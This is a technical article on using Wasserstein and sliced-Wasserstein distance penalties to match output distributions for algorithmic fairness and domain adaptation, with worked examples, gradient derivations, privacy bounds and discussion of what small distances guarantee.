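# Matching output distributions with Wasserstein and sliced-Wasserstein distances for fairness and domain adaptation

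## Groups, domains and the idea of matching output distributions

Distribution matching means training a machine-learning model so that its outputs, or its intermediate features, have the same distribution across two or more groups of people or datasets. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use it to make a model's scores look alike across groups such as men and women. In domain adaptation, the goal is a model that works on data unlike its training data. Both fields use nearly the same technique, adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the distributions. The penalty is often a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

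### Two problems, one objective

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score that estimates the probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. If scores tend to be lower among women than among men, the lender will reject a larger share of women. Here sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. The fairness problem is to make the two groups' score distributions similar while keeping the score useful for predicting repayment.

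Now take a shop that has thousands of labelled catalogue photographs and wants a classifier to recognise the same products in customers' phone snapshots, which nobody has labelled. The catalogue is the source domain and the snapshots are the target domain. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, describes this as the standard setting: labelled source samples, unlabelled target samples, and one list of classes that both domains share. The usual argument for matching the domains is a bound that Zhang takes from Ben-David and colleagues. For any classifier $h$,

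$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \beta.$$

The target error $R_T$ is at most the source error $R_S$, plus a discrepancy between the domains, plus a term $\beta$ for the error of the best single classifier on both domains together. Ordinary training lowers the source error and matching lowers the discrepancy. Zhang expects $\beta$ to be small enough to ignore. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because neither ordinary training nor matching keeps $\beta$ small.

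Both problems lead to the same objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write the fairness version as a utility loss plus a weighted fairness loss, and the general form is

$$\min_f \; L_{\text{task}}(f) + \lambda \, D(\hat P_0, \hat P_1).$$

The task loss measures ordinary prediction error. $\hat P_0$ and $\hat P_1$ are the empirical distributions of the two groups or domains, which give equal weight to each observed sample point, and $D$ is a distance between them. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much prediction error the model accepts in exchange for a smaller distance. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is trained on the task loss alone, without matching the groups. When $\lambda$ is very high, the model may give everyone the same score, which makes the distributions identical but is useless for prediction. The values of interest lie between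 these extremes.

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) replaces the penalty with a requirement that every pairwise distance between groups stay under a chosen tolerance. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of groups. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by measuring each group's distance to one central distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre, which has the smallest weighted sum of transport costs to all the groups.

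The formula also doesn't specify what to match. The simplest choice is to match scores, since each person has just one. Another is to match internal features, typically a vector of hundreds of numbers per image. If the distributions of features match exactly across groups, so do the distributions of any score that a model computes from them. But two groups can have the same distribution of scores even when their features can be used to tell them apart.

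A more demanding option is to match features together with labels, so that source kettles end up near target kettles and not near target toasters. Matching features alone assumes that the relationship between features and labels will then match too, which Zhang considers usually false in practice. The target domain has no labels, so many methods use the model's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, and any errors in these predictions affect the matching. In fairness problems, by contrast, the training data normally include the true outcome for both groups, so researchers can compare scores among people who share an outcome.

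### Wasserstein and sliced-Wasserstein distances

A transport plan states how much mass at each point of one distribution goes to each point of the other. Lu and Tsao (2026), in *Optimal transport meets speech*, stress that a plan may split the mass at a single point among several destinations, which is why a plan always exists. The distance W1 is the average distance that mass travels under the cheapest plan. W2 averages the squared distances and then takes the root, so a few long moves cost more than many short ones. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives the general definition:

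$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big( \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\pi(x,y) \Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$, and $d$ is the ordinary distance between two points.

For example, group A has two applicants with scores 0.2 and 0.5, and group B has two with scores 0.3 and 0.9. Each applicant carries half of their group's mass. The optimal plan pairs the two lower scores and the two higher scores, for moves of 0.1 and 0.4. So W1 is 0.25, and W2 is $\sqrt{(0.01+0.16)/2}$, or about 0.29. The opposite pairing would require moves of 0.7 and 0.2, which average 0.45.

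Suppose group B gains a third applicant, at 0.6. Each member of B now carries a third of the mass, so the plan has to split the other group's masses. The applicant at 0.2 sends a third to 0.3 and the remaining sixth to 0.6, while the applicant at 0.5 sends a sixth to 0.6 and a third to 0.9. Both distances stay the same in this example. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), a method for training fairer decision-tree models, also weights each member by one over the group's size. With these weights, the definition works for groups of unequal size, and a group of 50 has the same total weight as a group of 50,000.

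Sorting was enough to find the best plan in the example, and this holds on any line. Peyré proves that for every $p \ge 1$ the cheapest plan matches equal ranks, which gives

$$W_p^p(P,Q) = \int_0^1 \big| F_P^{-1}(u) - F_Q^{-1}(u) \big|^p \, du,$$

where $F_P^{-1}(u)$ is the score below which a share $u$ of the group falls. In words, W1 compares the median applicant of one group with the median applicant of the other, does the same at every other rank, and averages the gaps.

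Comparing distributions is stricter than comparing averages. Suppose both members of group A score 0.5, and the two members of group B score 0.1 and 0.9. The means are identical, yet W1 is 0.4, and a lender with a threshold of 0.6 would approve half of B and nobody in A. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier fairness methods often constrained only the mean scores, and those methods would not detect this difference.

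Features are harder, because points in a space of hundreds of dimensions have no natural order to sort by. The sliced-Wasserstein distance gets around this by projecting both samples onto a line, computing the easy one-dimensional distance there, and averaging over lines in all directions. As Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, defines it,

$$SW_p(P,Q) = \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[ W_p^p(\theta_\# P, \theta_\# Q) \big] \Big)^{1/p},$$

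where $\theta$ is a direction drawn uniformly at random and $\theta_\# P$ is the distribution of $P$ after projection onto it. In practice a program averages over a finite number of random directions. The exact distance, over all directions, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, since the projections of a distribution in every direction together determine it completely.

The sliced distance is on a smaller scale than W2, though. If one source image lies at the feature point (0, 0) and one target image at (3, 4), W2 between them is 5. Projection shortens that gap by a different amount in each direction, and sliced W2 is $5/\sqrt{2}$, about 3.5. Nguyen gives a general inequality which implies that sliced W2 is at most W2 divided by $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, with equality when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. With 512 features, the sliced distance for such a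 shift is therefore about 1/23 of W2, and a $\lambda$ tuned for one distance will be badly off for the other.

A small sliced distance only weakly guarantees a small W1. For data in a bounded region, the upper bound on W1 grows with the sliced distance raised to the power $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With nine features, cutting the sliced distance a thousandfold only halves the bound. This is a worst case, and real features may behave much better, but a tiny sliced penalty on high-dimensional features does not by itself show that the full distributions are close.

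### Why samples call for this kind of distance

Training uses samples, and two samples of finely graded scores rarely share a value. Several classical measures fail in this case because they compare probabilities point by point. Kullback-Leibler divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities, and total variation adds up their absolute differences.

Suppose group A has one applicant with a score of 0.50 and group B has one with a score of 0.51. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, because A puts mass where B has none, and total variation is at its maximum. If the second applicant's score moves to 0.90, neither value changes, but W1 rises from 0.01 to 0.40. Peyré states the general result that, for any two distinct point masses, total variation stays at its maximum however close they are, while the Wasserstein distance equals the distance between them. This matters for a training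 penalty because a quantity that does not change when scores move gives the optimiser no indication of which way to move them. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing Wasserstein distances.

The advantage is limited. Density-based measures also become usable if each sample is first smoothed into a continuous curve. Liu and colleagues do roughly this with their own penalty, but they have to choose how much to smooth. The difference also fades when outputs can take only a few values, because W1 and total variation then bound each other up to constants, as Peyré shows. For yes-or-no decisions, W1 is proportional to total variation and equals the gap between the two approval rates.

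Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one of two common alternatives to Wasserstein distances in both fairness and domain adaptation. It uses a similarity function, the kernel, to map every sample point $x$ to a vector $\phi(x)$, and measures the distance between the two samples' average vectors, $\big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \phi(y_j) \big\|$. Like Wasserstein distances, MMD can compare samples that share no points, and it doesn't require a transport plan. However, the choice of kernel determines which differences it detects.

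An adversarial domain classifier is a second network that learns to predict a sample's domain or group from its features, while the main network learns features that make the prediction fail. Training the two networks against each other amounts to estimating a distance between distributions, and Peyré shows that the distance depends on how the classifier is constrained. Limiting how steeply the classifier's output can change gives W1. The original version, which has no such limit, corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum once the samples no longer overlap, much as total variation does.

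### What "equal" can mean

So far the groups' distributions have simply been "the same" or "different". Fairness research has more exact terms. Write $A$ for the group, $Y$ for the true outcome, $S$ for the score and $\hat Y$ for the decision. Demographic parity requires an equal share of favourable decisions in every group:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a') \quad \text{for all groups } a, a'.$$

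Demographic parity applies at a single threshold, so a lender who satisfies it at 0.5 may violate it at 0.6. Strong demographic parity, a term from Jiang and colleagues, requires the whole distribution of $S$ to be equal across groups, so that demographic parity holds at every threshold. A Wasserstein penalty on scores is meant to enforce this stronger condition, and W1 can also measure how far a model is from satisfying it. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing models from limited data, uses W1 this way. Terminology varies, and Wang and colleagues call strong demographic parity "exact demographic parity".

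Equalised odds brings in the true outcome. It requires

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a') \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1,$$

which means equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would default. Equal opportunity, which Liu and colleagues use, keeps only the half about those who would repay. A penalty can target either criterion by comparing score distributions separately within each outcome.

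These criteria can conflict when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is its true share of positive labels, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would repay. A flawless predictor approves exactly the people who would repay, so it satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

In domain adaptation, two domains can differ by covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ differs between domains while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the phone snapshots might be darker than the catalogue photographs, but a picture of a kettle is still a picture of a kettle. Under label shift, the class proportions $P(Y)$ differ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, shoes might appear in half of the catalogue photographs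 but only a tenth of the snapshots. Label shift is the counterpart of unequal base rates in fairness and causes the same kind of difficulty, because a correct classifier should then produce different output distributions in the two domains.

### Where the penalties came from

Lu and Tsao trace optimal transport to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781 and to Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 reformulation, which introduced transport plans. Nguyen dates the sliced distance to work in computer graphics by Julien Rabin and colleagues in 2011. In fairness, this line of work begins with Feldman and colleagues, who in 2015 proposed repairing the data to remove disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others. Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes (2025), in *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients*, credit that work with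 first treating the Wasserstein distance between groups as the natural measure of what is given up for fairness. In domain adaptation, Courty and colleagues used optimal transport in a 2017 paper to move source samples onto the target domain. Researchers then began using the distances in the training objective rather than to change the data. In 2018 Tolstikhin and colleagues used a Wasserstein distance, and Kolouri and colleagues a sliced one, to shape the features that a network learns. In 2019 Lee and colleagues applied the sliced distance to domain adaptation, and Jiang and colleagues added a W1 penalty on scores to logistic regression.

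## How the distance is computed and trained against

Gradient descent requires a penalty's value and its gradient, which describes how the value changes as each score moves. When the scores lie on a line, we can compute both by sorting them.

### Sorting, pairing and the gradient

Suppose one group has $n$ scores and the other has $m$, sorted from lowest to highest as $U_1,\dots,U_n$ and $V_1,\dots,V_m$. Since each score carries an equal share of its group's mass, $U_i$ covers the ranks from $(i-1)/n$ to $i/n$, and $V_j$ covers those from $(j-1)/m$ to $j/m$. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues weight each pair of scores by the length of the overlap between their ranks:

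$$R_{ij} = \text{length}\left( \left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}, \tfrac{i}{n}\right] \cap \left(\tfrac{j-1}{m}, \tfrac{j}{m}\right] \right), \qquad W_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_{ij}\,(U_i - V_j)^2 .$$

When the two groups are the same size, each score is matched only with the score of the same rank in the other group, and the formula becomes the average squared difference between matched scores.

Take scores of 0.2 and 0.6 in one group and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in the other. The score 0.2 covers the lower half of its group. In the other group, 0.1 covers the lowest third and 0.4 the middle third, so 0.2 overlaps with 0.1 over a third of the ranks and with 0.4 over a sixth. The full set of weights is:

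| | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The four pairs with positive weight have squared gaps of 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. Their weighted sum is 0.02, so $W_2$ is about 0.14.

As long as no score changes rank, the weights stay fixed, and the gradient follows by ordinary differentiation:

$$\frac{\partial W_2^2}{\partial U_i} = 2\sum_{j} R_{ij}(U_i - V_j), \qquad \frac{\partial W_2^2}{\partial V_j} = 2\sum_{i} R_{ij}(V_j - U_i).$$

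The gradient on a score is proportional to the gap between that score and the weighted average of its partners. The partners of 0.2 are 0.1 and 0.4, with twice as much weight on 0.1, so they average 0.2. The partners of 0.6 average 0.6, so the gradient is zero on both scores in the smaller group. In the larger group, the gradient is about −0.067 on 0.1, zero on 0.4 and 0.067 on 0.7. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises 0.1 and lowers 0.7.

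If the smaller group stayed fixed, the larger group would settle at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The squared distance would then be about 0.013 rather than zero, because half of the middle score's weight is matched to the smaller group's lower score and half to its higher one. When two group sizes have no common factor, as with 2 and 3, the sample distance reaches zero only if everyone has the same score. The leftover distance is negligible for groups of thousands, but in a small minibatch it adds to the sampling error.

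With the same weights, W1 gives a different gradient because it replaces each gap with its sign, so a partner's pull depends on its weight but not its distance. In the example, the score 0.2 is pulled towards 0.1 by 1/3 and towards 0.4 by 1/6, so gradient descent lowers it. W1 therefore moves a score towards the median of its partners, rather than towards their average as W2 does.

A model's scores depend on its parameters $\theta$, so the last step is the chain rule:

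$$\nabla_\theta W_2^2 = 2\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,(U_i - V_j)\,(\nabla_\theta U_i - \nabla_\theta V_j).$$

The program sorts the current scores, treats the weights as constants, takes a gradient step and sorts again. When two scores are equal, they have no unique order and the gradient is undefined. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues suggest choosing either order and using the resulting gradient, though it is strictly incorrect. They note that earlier methods did this implicitly and still trained well.

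### Penalties on scores

Jiang and colleagues apply W1 to logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a person's features and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Their objective compares each group's scores $\hat P_a$ with a barycentre $\bar P$:

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\beta \sum_a W_1(\hat P_a, \bar P).$$

Training starts from an ordinary logistic regression. At each step the program pairs each group's sorted scores with a sorted sample from the barycentre, using the same overlap weights as above, and updates the parameters. Most weights are zero, so computing the gradient takes time proportional to the number of people, $N$, once the scores are sorted. Sorting brings the total to order $N \log N$. A step took about 0.02 seconds on average.

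The barycentre has to be approximated. Jiang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 50 or 90 bins, solve for the share of mass in each bin, and draw a sample from the result. Their algorithm can recompute the barycentre every $K$ steps, but in the experiments they set $K$ higher than the total number of steps, so they computed it only once, from the model's scores before any penalty was applied.

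Jiang and colleagues weight the groups by size. With two groups, the best target under W1 is then the larger group's own distribution, because shifting the target towards the smaller group would increase the distance for more people than it would reduce it for. Apart from the approximation error, only the smaller group therefore has to move initially. A W2 barycentre would lie between the two groups.

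Jiang and colleagues tried setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 and 0. At 0, the objective has no task loss, so any remaining accuracy comes from the starting model. The number of training steps then controls the trade-off, and they describe early stopping as an effective way to set it.

They train two versions of the model, one with the sensitive attribute as an input and one without. In a logistic regression, including the attribute lets the model raise or lower a whole group's scores with a single coefficient. Without it, the model has to change the weights on other features associated with group membership, such as occupation. The second version suits settings where rules forbid using the attribute in deployment, but training still requires everyone's group to compute the penalty.

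Neural networks train on minibatches, which may contain too few people from a group to estimate its distribution. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, used batches of 50 on the Adult census data, where men outnumber women by about two to one, so a typical batch has about 17 women. To avoid estimating a distribution from 17 scores, they used separate data to estimate the distributions and to compute the gradient.

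Before each step, Risser and colleagues' program computes both groups' cumulative distributions from the whole training set, or from a large random subsample if the set is very big. For each person in the minibatch, it looks up the person's rank in their own group and finds the score at the same rank in the other group. The gradient on that person's score is proportional to the difference between the two scores. The drawback is that every step requires up-to-date scores for many people outside the batch. The program also approximates the gradient on a grid of score values, whereas the formula with $R_{ij}$ is exact for a finite sample.

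Both of these penalties aim at strong demographic parity. To aim at equalised odds, a method can match scores separately within each true label:

$$W_2^2(\hat P_{0,\,Y=1},\, \hat P_{1,\,Y=1}) + W_2^2(\hat P_{0,\,Y=0},\, \hat P_{1,\,Y=0}).$$

Keeping only the first term targets equal opportunity, which Risser and colleagues implement by computing the cumulative distributions only on people with the relevant label. The computation is otherwise unchanged, but this restriction divides the data further. About 24 per cent of the Adult training examples have a positive label, and the share is lower among women, so a batch of 50 would have at most about four women with a positive label.

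Risser and colleagues also propose matching the distributions of squared errors, $(S - Y)^2$, where $S$ is the score and $Y$ the true label. They present this as a way to combine the two conditions of equalised odds, but it is a different criterion when base rates differ. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups satisfies equalised odds. If 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would repay, its error rates are 18 and 16 per cent. The squared-error penalty would push the model away from this solution, although the within-label penalty on its decisions would be zero.

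### Training on private data

A fairness penalty uses sensitive attributes, and a trained model can leak information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding randomness to training. A training procedure $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $E$ of possible results,

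$$P(\mathcal M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal M(D') \in E) + \delta .$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer of the trained model can learn little about whether it was trained on $D$ or $D'$. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to each gradient, scaled to the gradient's sensitivity, which is the largest change that replacing one person's data could cause.

For an ordinary loss the sensitivity is easy to bound, because the loss is an average with one term per person. A Wasserstein distance has no such structure. Replacing one low score with a high one shifts the rank of everyone in between, and so changes many people's partners at once. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues prove that the total effect is nevertheless small. Each person in between moves by only one rank, and these changes add up to at most the width of the score range, divided by the group's size. If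 all scores lie between $-M$ and $M$ and no score's gradient with respect to the parameters exceeds $L$, the sensitivity of the fairness penalty's gradient is at most

$$\frac{16\,M L}{\min(n_0, n_1)},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups.

The size of the smaller group determines the noise. With $M = L = 1$, two groups of 5,250 people give a bound of about 0.003, while groups of 10,000 and 500 give 0.032. The total is the same, but the unbalanced data require about ten times as much noise for the same protection. The noise also scales with the weight on the penalty, so protecting privacy while enforcing fairness requires the most noise when one group is rare.

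Neural networks rarely satisfy the two assumptions, so the method enforces them by clipping any output or derivative that exceeds its limit. In each training step, the program draws a batch, clips, computes the Wasserstein gradient, adds noise and updates the model, tracking the total privacy loss as it goes. Clipping biases the gradient, and it slows training because the program must compute the derivatives of each person's output separately. The proof treats the group sizes as fixed, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover how many people belong to each group.

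*Differentially Private Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Rakotomamonjy and Ralaivola, 2021) makes the value of the distance private. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues, whose method was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, point out that this is not enough when the model being trained also processes the private data, as it does with a fairness penalty, because the model's parameters then affect the private scores themselves.

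### Slicing

For features, the sliced distance reuses the same sorting procedure. A program draws $M$ random directions, sorts the two samples' projections along each direction, applies the overlap weights if the samples differ in size, and averages the results.

A small example shows why the directions have to be random. Two source images have features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two target images have features (0, 1) and (1, 0). Along either axis, both domains have one image at 0 and one at 1, so comparing the features one at a time shows no difference. Along the diagonal, the source images lie at 0 and 1.41 while both target images lie at 0.71, so the one-dimensional W2 is 0.71. Averaged over all directions, the sliced W2 is about 0.43. The full W2 is 1 because every source image is one unit from every target image.

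The gradient of the sliced distance is also an average over directions, each of which gives every point a one-dimensional gradient along that direction. Because of this averaging, the privacy bound of Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues extends to sliced distances.

The main attraction of slicing is that it takes less computation. For $n$ points with $d$ features, it takes about $Mnd$ multiplications and $M$ sorts, each taking time proportional to $n \log n$. An exact transport plan between high-dimensional samples is the solution of a linear programme, and the computation needed to solve it grows faster than the square of the sample size, according to *DeepJDOT* (Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues, 2018). Two domains with 60,000 images each would require a plan with 3.6 billion entries.

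The number of directions needed depends on the data. Lee, Batra and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Wasserstein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that 128 gave stable training on digits and traffic signs. They sliced classifier outputs with 10 or 43 dimensions, so this number may not carry over to features with hundreds. If $M$ is smaller than $d$, some differences between the domains are at right angles to every direction drawn in a training step, so that step can't detect them. Lee and colleagues draw new directions at every step, so later steps can still detect a difference that one step misses.

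*Continuous Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Stabilized Representations and Experience Replay* (Rostami, 2024) applies the sliced distance directly to features, in a setting where new domains keep arriving and the source data are no longer available. After training on the source, the method fits a Gaussian to each class's features. It later draws feature vectors from these Gaussians, keeps those that the classifier labels with high confidence, and penalises the sliced distance between them and the new domain's features. The sliced distance suits this method well because it can be computed from samples alone. The quality of the match depends on how well a single Gaussian describes each class.

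### Matching domains

Domain adaptation methods differ in what they compare as well as in how they compute the distance. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, match source and target features without constructing a transport plan. They use a second formula for W1, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[f(x)].$$

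The supremum is over all functions $f$ whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. If the source is one point at 0.90 and the target is one point at 0.50, the function $f(x)=x$ gives a difference of 0.40, which equals the distance between them and is the largest difference any such function can give.

In practice, a second neural network, the critic, takes the place of $f$. Shen and colleagues train it to make its average output on source features exceed its average output on target features by as much as possible. A penalty keeps its slope near one at the source points, the target points and random points on the lines between them. Each round uses 32 source and 32 target samples and trains the critic for five steps, then the classifier and the feature extractor for one step each. The classifier lowers its error on the source labels, and the feature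 extractor lowers both that error and the critic's estimate of W1. The source labels are needed because the feature extractor could otherwise make the estimated distance zero by mapping every image to the same point.

The estimated distance is too low when the critic has not finished training. It can be too high when the critic exceeds the slope limit, since the penalty discourages steepness without forbidding it. However, the critic carries over from one minibatch to the next, so it reflects more data than the current 64 samples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes longer than an ordinary adversarial domain classifier.

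Nothing in this approach prevents source kettles from matching target toasters, because the critic uses no labels. Damodaran and colleagues address this by including labels in the transport cost. They build on a method called JDOT, from *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which learns a transport plan and a classifier together. JDOT measured distances between raw images and computed one plan for the whole dataset. DeepJDOT measures them between a network's features and computes a plan for each minibatch. The cost of pairing source image $i$ with target image $j$ is

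$$C_{ij} = \alpha \,\| g(x_i^s) - g(x_j^t) \|^2 + \lambda_t \, L\big(y_i^s, f(g(x_j^t))\big),$$

where $g$ extracts features, $f$ classifies them and $L$ is the cross-entropy between the source image's true label and the target image's predicted one.

Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the network fixed and computes the exact optimal transport plan for the minibatch. It then updates the network, keeping that plan fixed, to reduce the transport objective for the matched pairs plus the ordinary classification loss on the source images. This update pulls paired images together in feature space and trains the classifier to give each target image the labels of its source partners.

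Suppose the network gives a snapshot a 90 per cent probability of showing a kettle and 10 per cent of showing a toaster. The cross-entropy is 0.11 for pairing it with a catalogue kettle and 2.30 for pairing it with a catalogue toaster. If the snapshot's features are equally close to both, the label term makes the kettle the preferred match. But if the snapshot shows a toaster, that match is wrong, and the next update reinforces the mistake. With the weights that Damodaran and colleagues used for digits, the difference between the two cross-entropies counts only as much as a difference of 0.22 in squared feature distance, so feature distances can easily outweigh the predictions.

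The transport plan for a minibatch also differs from the plan for the full data, because a sample whose best match is missing from the batch has to pair with another one. Damodaran and colleagues accept this and suggest that the extra connections may provide useful smoothing. They also use large batches, with 500 images per domain for digits and about 4,000 for their largest task. The digit batches have 50 source images of each of the ten classes, so the plan has to match a tenth of the target mass to each class, whatever the target's true proportions are. Lee and colleagues criticise this kind of forced pairing as a practical restriction when balanced source and target samples aren't available.

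Their own method applies the sliced distance to something else entirely. It takes its framework from Saito and colleagues, with one feature generator $G$ and two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that both use its features. Each round has three steps:

1. Train $G$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ to classify the labelled source images correctly.
2. Freeze $G$. Update the two classifiers to increase the sliced distance between their outputs on target images, while keeping them accurate on the source.
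3. Freeze the classifiers. Update $G$ to reduce the same distance on target images.

Two classifiers trained on the same source labels should agree on target images that resemble the source but can disagree on others. Step 2 finds the images on which they can disagree, and step 3 changes the features of those images to reduce the disagreement.

Lee and colleagues therefore compare $C_1$'s outputs with $C_2$'s outputs on the same target images. They never measure a distance between source and target features, although their method appears in lists of methods that do. They call the distance a sliced W1, but their default cost is the squared gap, so they minimise a squared sliced W2, up to a constant factor.

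Sorting also loses track of which output belongs to which image. Suppose $C_1$ labels one snapshot a kettle and another a toaster, and $C_2$ labels them the other way round. The two sets of outputs are identical, so the sliced distance is zero even though the classifiers disagree on both images. Saito and colleagues' original measure, which compares the outputs image by image, would be at its maximum. Large-scale swaps are unlikely when both classifiers learn from the same source labels, but the distance alone doesn't prevent them.

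Comparing two classifiers has an advantage when class proportions differ between source and target. Suppose shoes make up half of the catalogue and a tenth of the snapshots. If the two classifiers agree on every snapshot, the sliced distance between their outputs is still zero. A penalty on the distance between source and target features would be positive, provided the features separate shoes from everything else, and training would then push the model to blur that separation.

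## What the proofs say equal output distributions guarantee

For scores between 0 and 1, W1 has an exact meaning in terms of decisions. It equals the gap between the two groups' selection rates, averaged over all possible thresholds. Jiang and colleagues proved this identity, which is the main reason for treating a W1 penalty as a fairness penalty. If $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the scores of random members of the two groups and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

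$$W_1(P_0,P_1) = \int_0^1 \big| P(S_0 > \tau) - P(S_1 > \tau) \big| \, d\tau .$$

### Why W1 is an average gap in selection rates

The proof looks at what a threshold does to the pairs in a transport plan.

1. Take a pair with scores $x$ and $y$. A threshold splits the pair, selecting one member and rejecting the other, if it falls between $x$ and $y$. For a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of a split is $|x-y|$.
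2. The average of $|x-y|$ over all pairs is the cost of the plan. So the cost of any plan equals the average share of pairs that a random threshold splits.
3. At a given threshold, an unsplit pair adds equally to both groups' selection rates. Only split pairs can create a gap, so the gap is at most the share of split pairs. Every plan therefore costs at least as much as the average gap.
4. The cheapest plan pairs people of equal rank. Under this plan, the selected members of all the pairs that a threshold splits belong to the same group. The gap then equals the share of split pairs, so W1 equals the average gap.

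In the earlier example, group A has scores 0.2 and 0.5, group B has scores 0.3 and 0.9, and W1 is 0.25. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3 select half of A and all of B. Thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 select nobody in A and half of B. At all other thresholds, the selection rates are equal. The gap in selection rates is therefore 0.5 over half of the range from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.25, the same as W1.

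If W1 is zero, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates is zero at every threshold, which is strong demographic parity. A gap at even one threshold would continue over a short range above it, making the average gap, and therefore W1, positive. The same guarantee holds for W2, which is never smaller than W1 and so is also zero only when the distributions are equal.

In trained models too, the gap in mean scores can be much smaller than W1. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that a fairness penalty on models trained to predict employment reduced the gap between men's and women's mean scores by 94 per cent, but reduced W1, the threshold-averaged gap, by only 54 per cent.

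### What a small distance leaves open

In practice a penalty rarely reaches zero, and a small W1 guarantees much less than a W1 of zero. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. W1 is 0.02, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the lender rejects everyone in the first group and accepts everyone in the second. W1 is small because it averages the gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds, and the gap exists at only 2 per cent of them.

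More generally, if W1 is $w$, at most a fraction $w/g$ of thresholds can have a gap of $g$ or more. If W1 is 0.02, for example, at most a tenth of thresholds can have a gap of 20 percentage points or more, but the lender's own threshold could be one of them.

The alternative is to measure the largest gap at any threshold, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *OT-FairBoost* uses it to define demographic parity for regression. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the largest gap is at most W1 divided by the length of the range over which that gap occurs. In the example, this bound is 0.02/0.02, or 1, which allows total disparity, although they conclude that the two measures are rather similar.

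The guarantee is stronger when scores are spread out. If the density of one group's scores never exceeds $C$, the largest gap is at most $\sqrt{2C\,W_1}$, because a gap of $g$ can then shrink only gradually as the threshold moves and so adds at least $g^2/(2C)$ to the average. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $C$ is 1, and a $W_1$ of 0.02 limits the gap in approval rates to 20 percentage points, which is still large.

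Typical cases may be better than these bounds suggest. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (2018) reports simulations with logistic scores in which controlling the Wasserstein distance also controlled disparate impact. The 0.49 and 0.51 example is possible, but a lender can rule it out by checking the gap at the threshold it uses.

W1 also gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, argue that matching the whole distribution can reduce accuracy unnecessarily when only part of it is of concern. Their method constrains only the tails. This suits a scholarship committee that considers only the highest scores, but it gives up the guarantee for scores outside the tails.

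### Rescaled scores and rank-based measures

W1 depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the lender in the example relabels 0.49 as 0.1 and 0.51 as 0.9. The applicants stay in the same order, and a threshold of 0.5 selects the same people, but W1 rises from 0.02 to 0.8. The reverse relabelling would make a large disparity look small.

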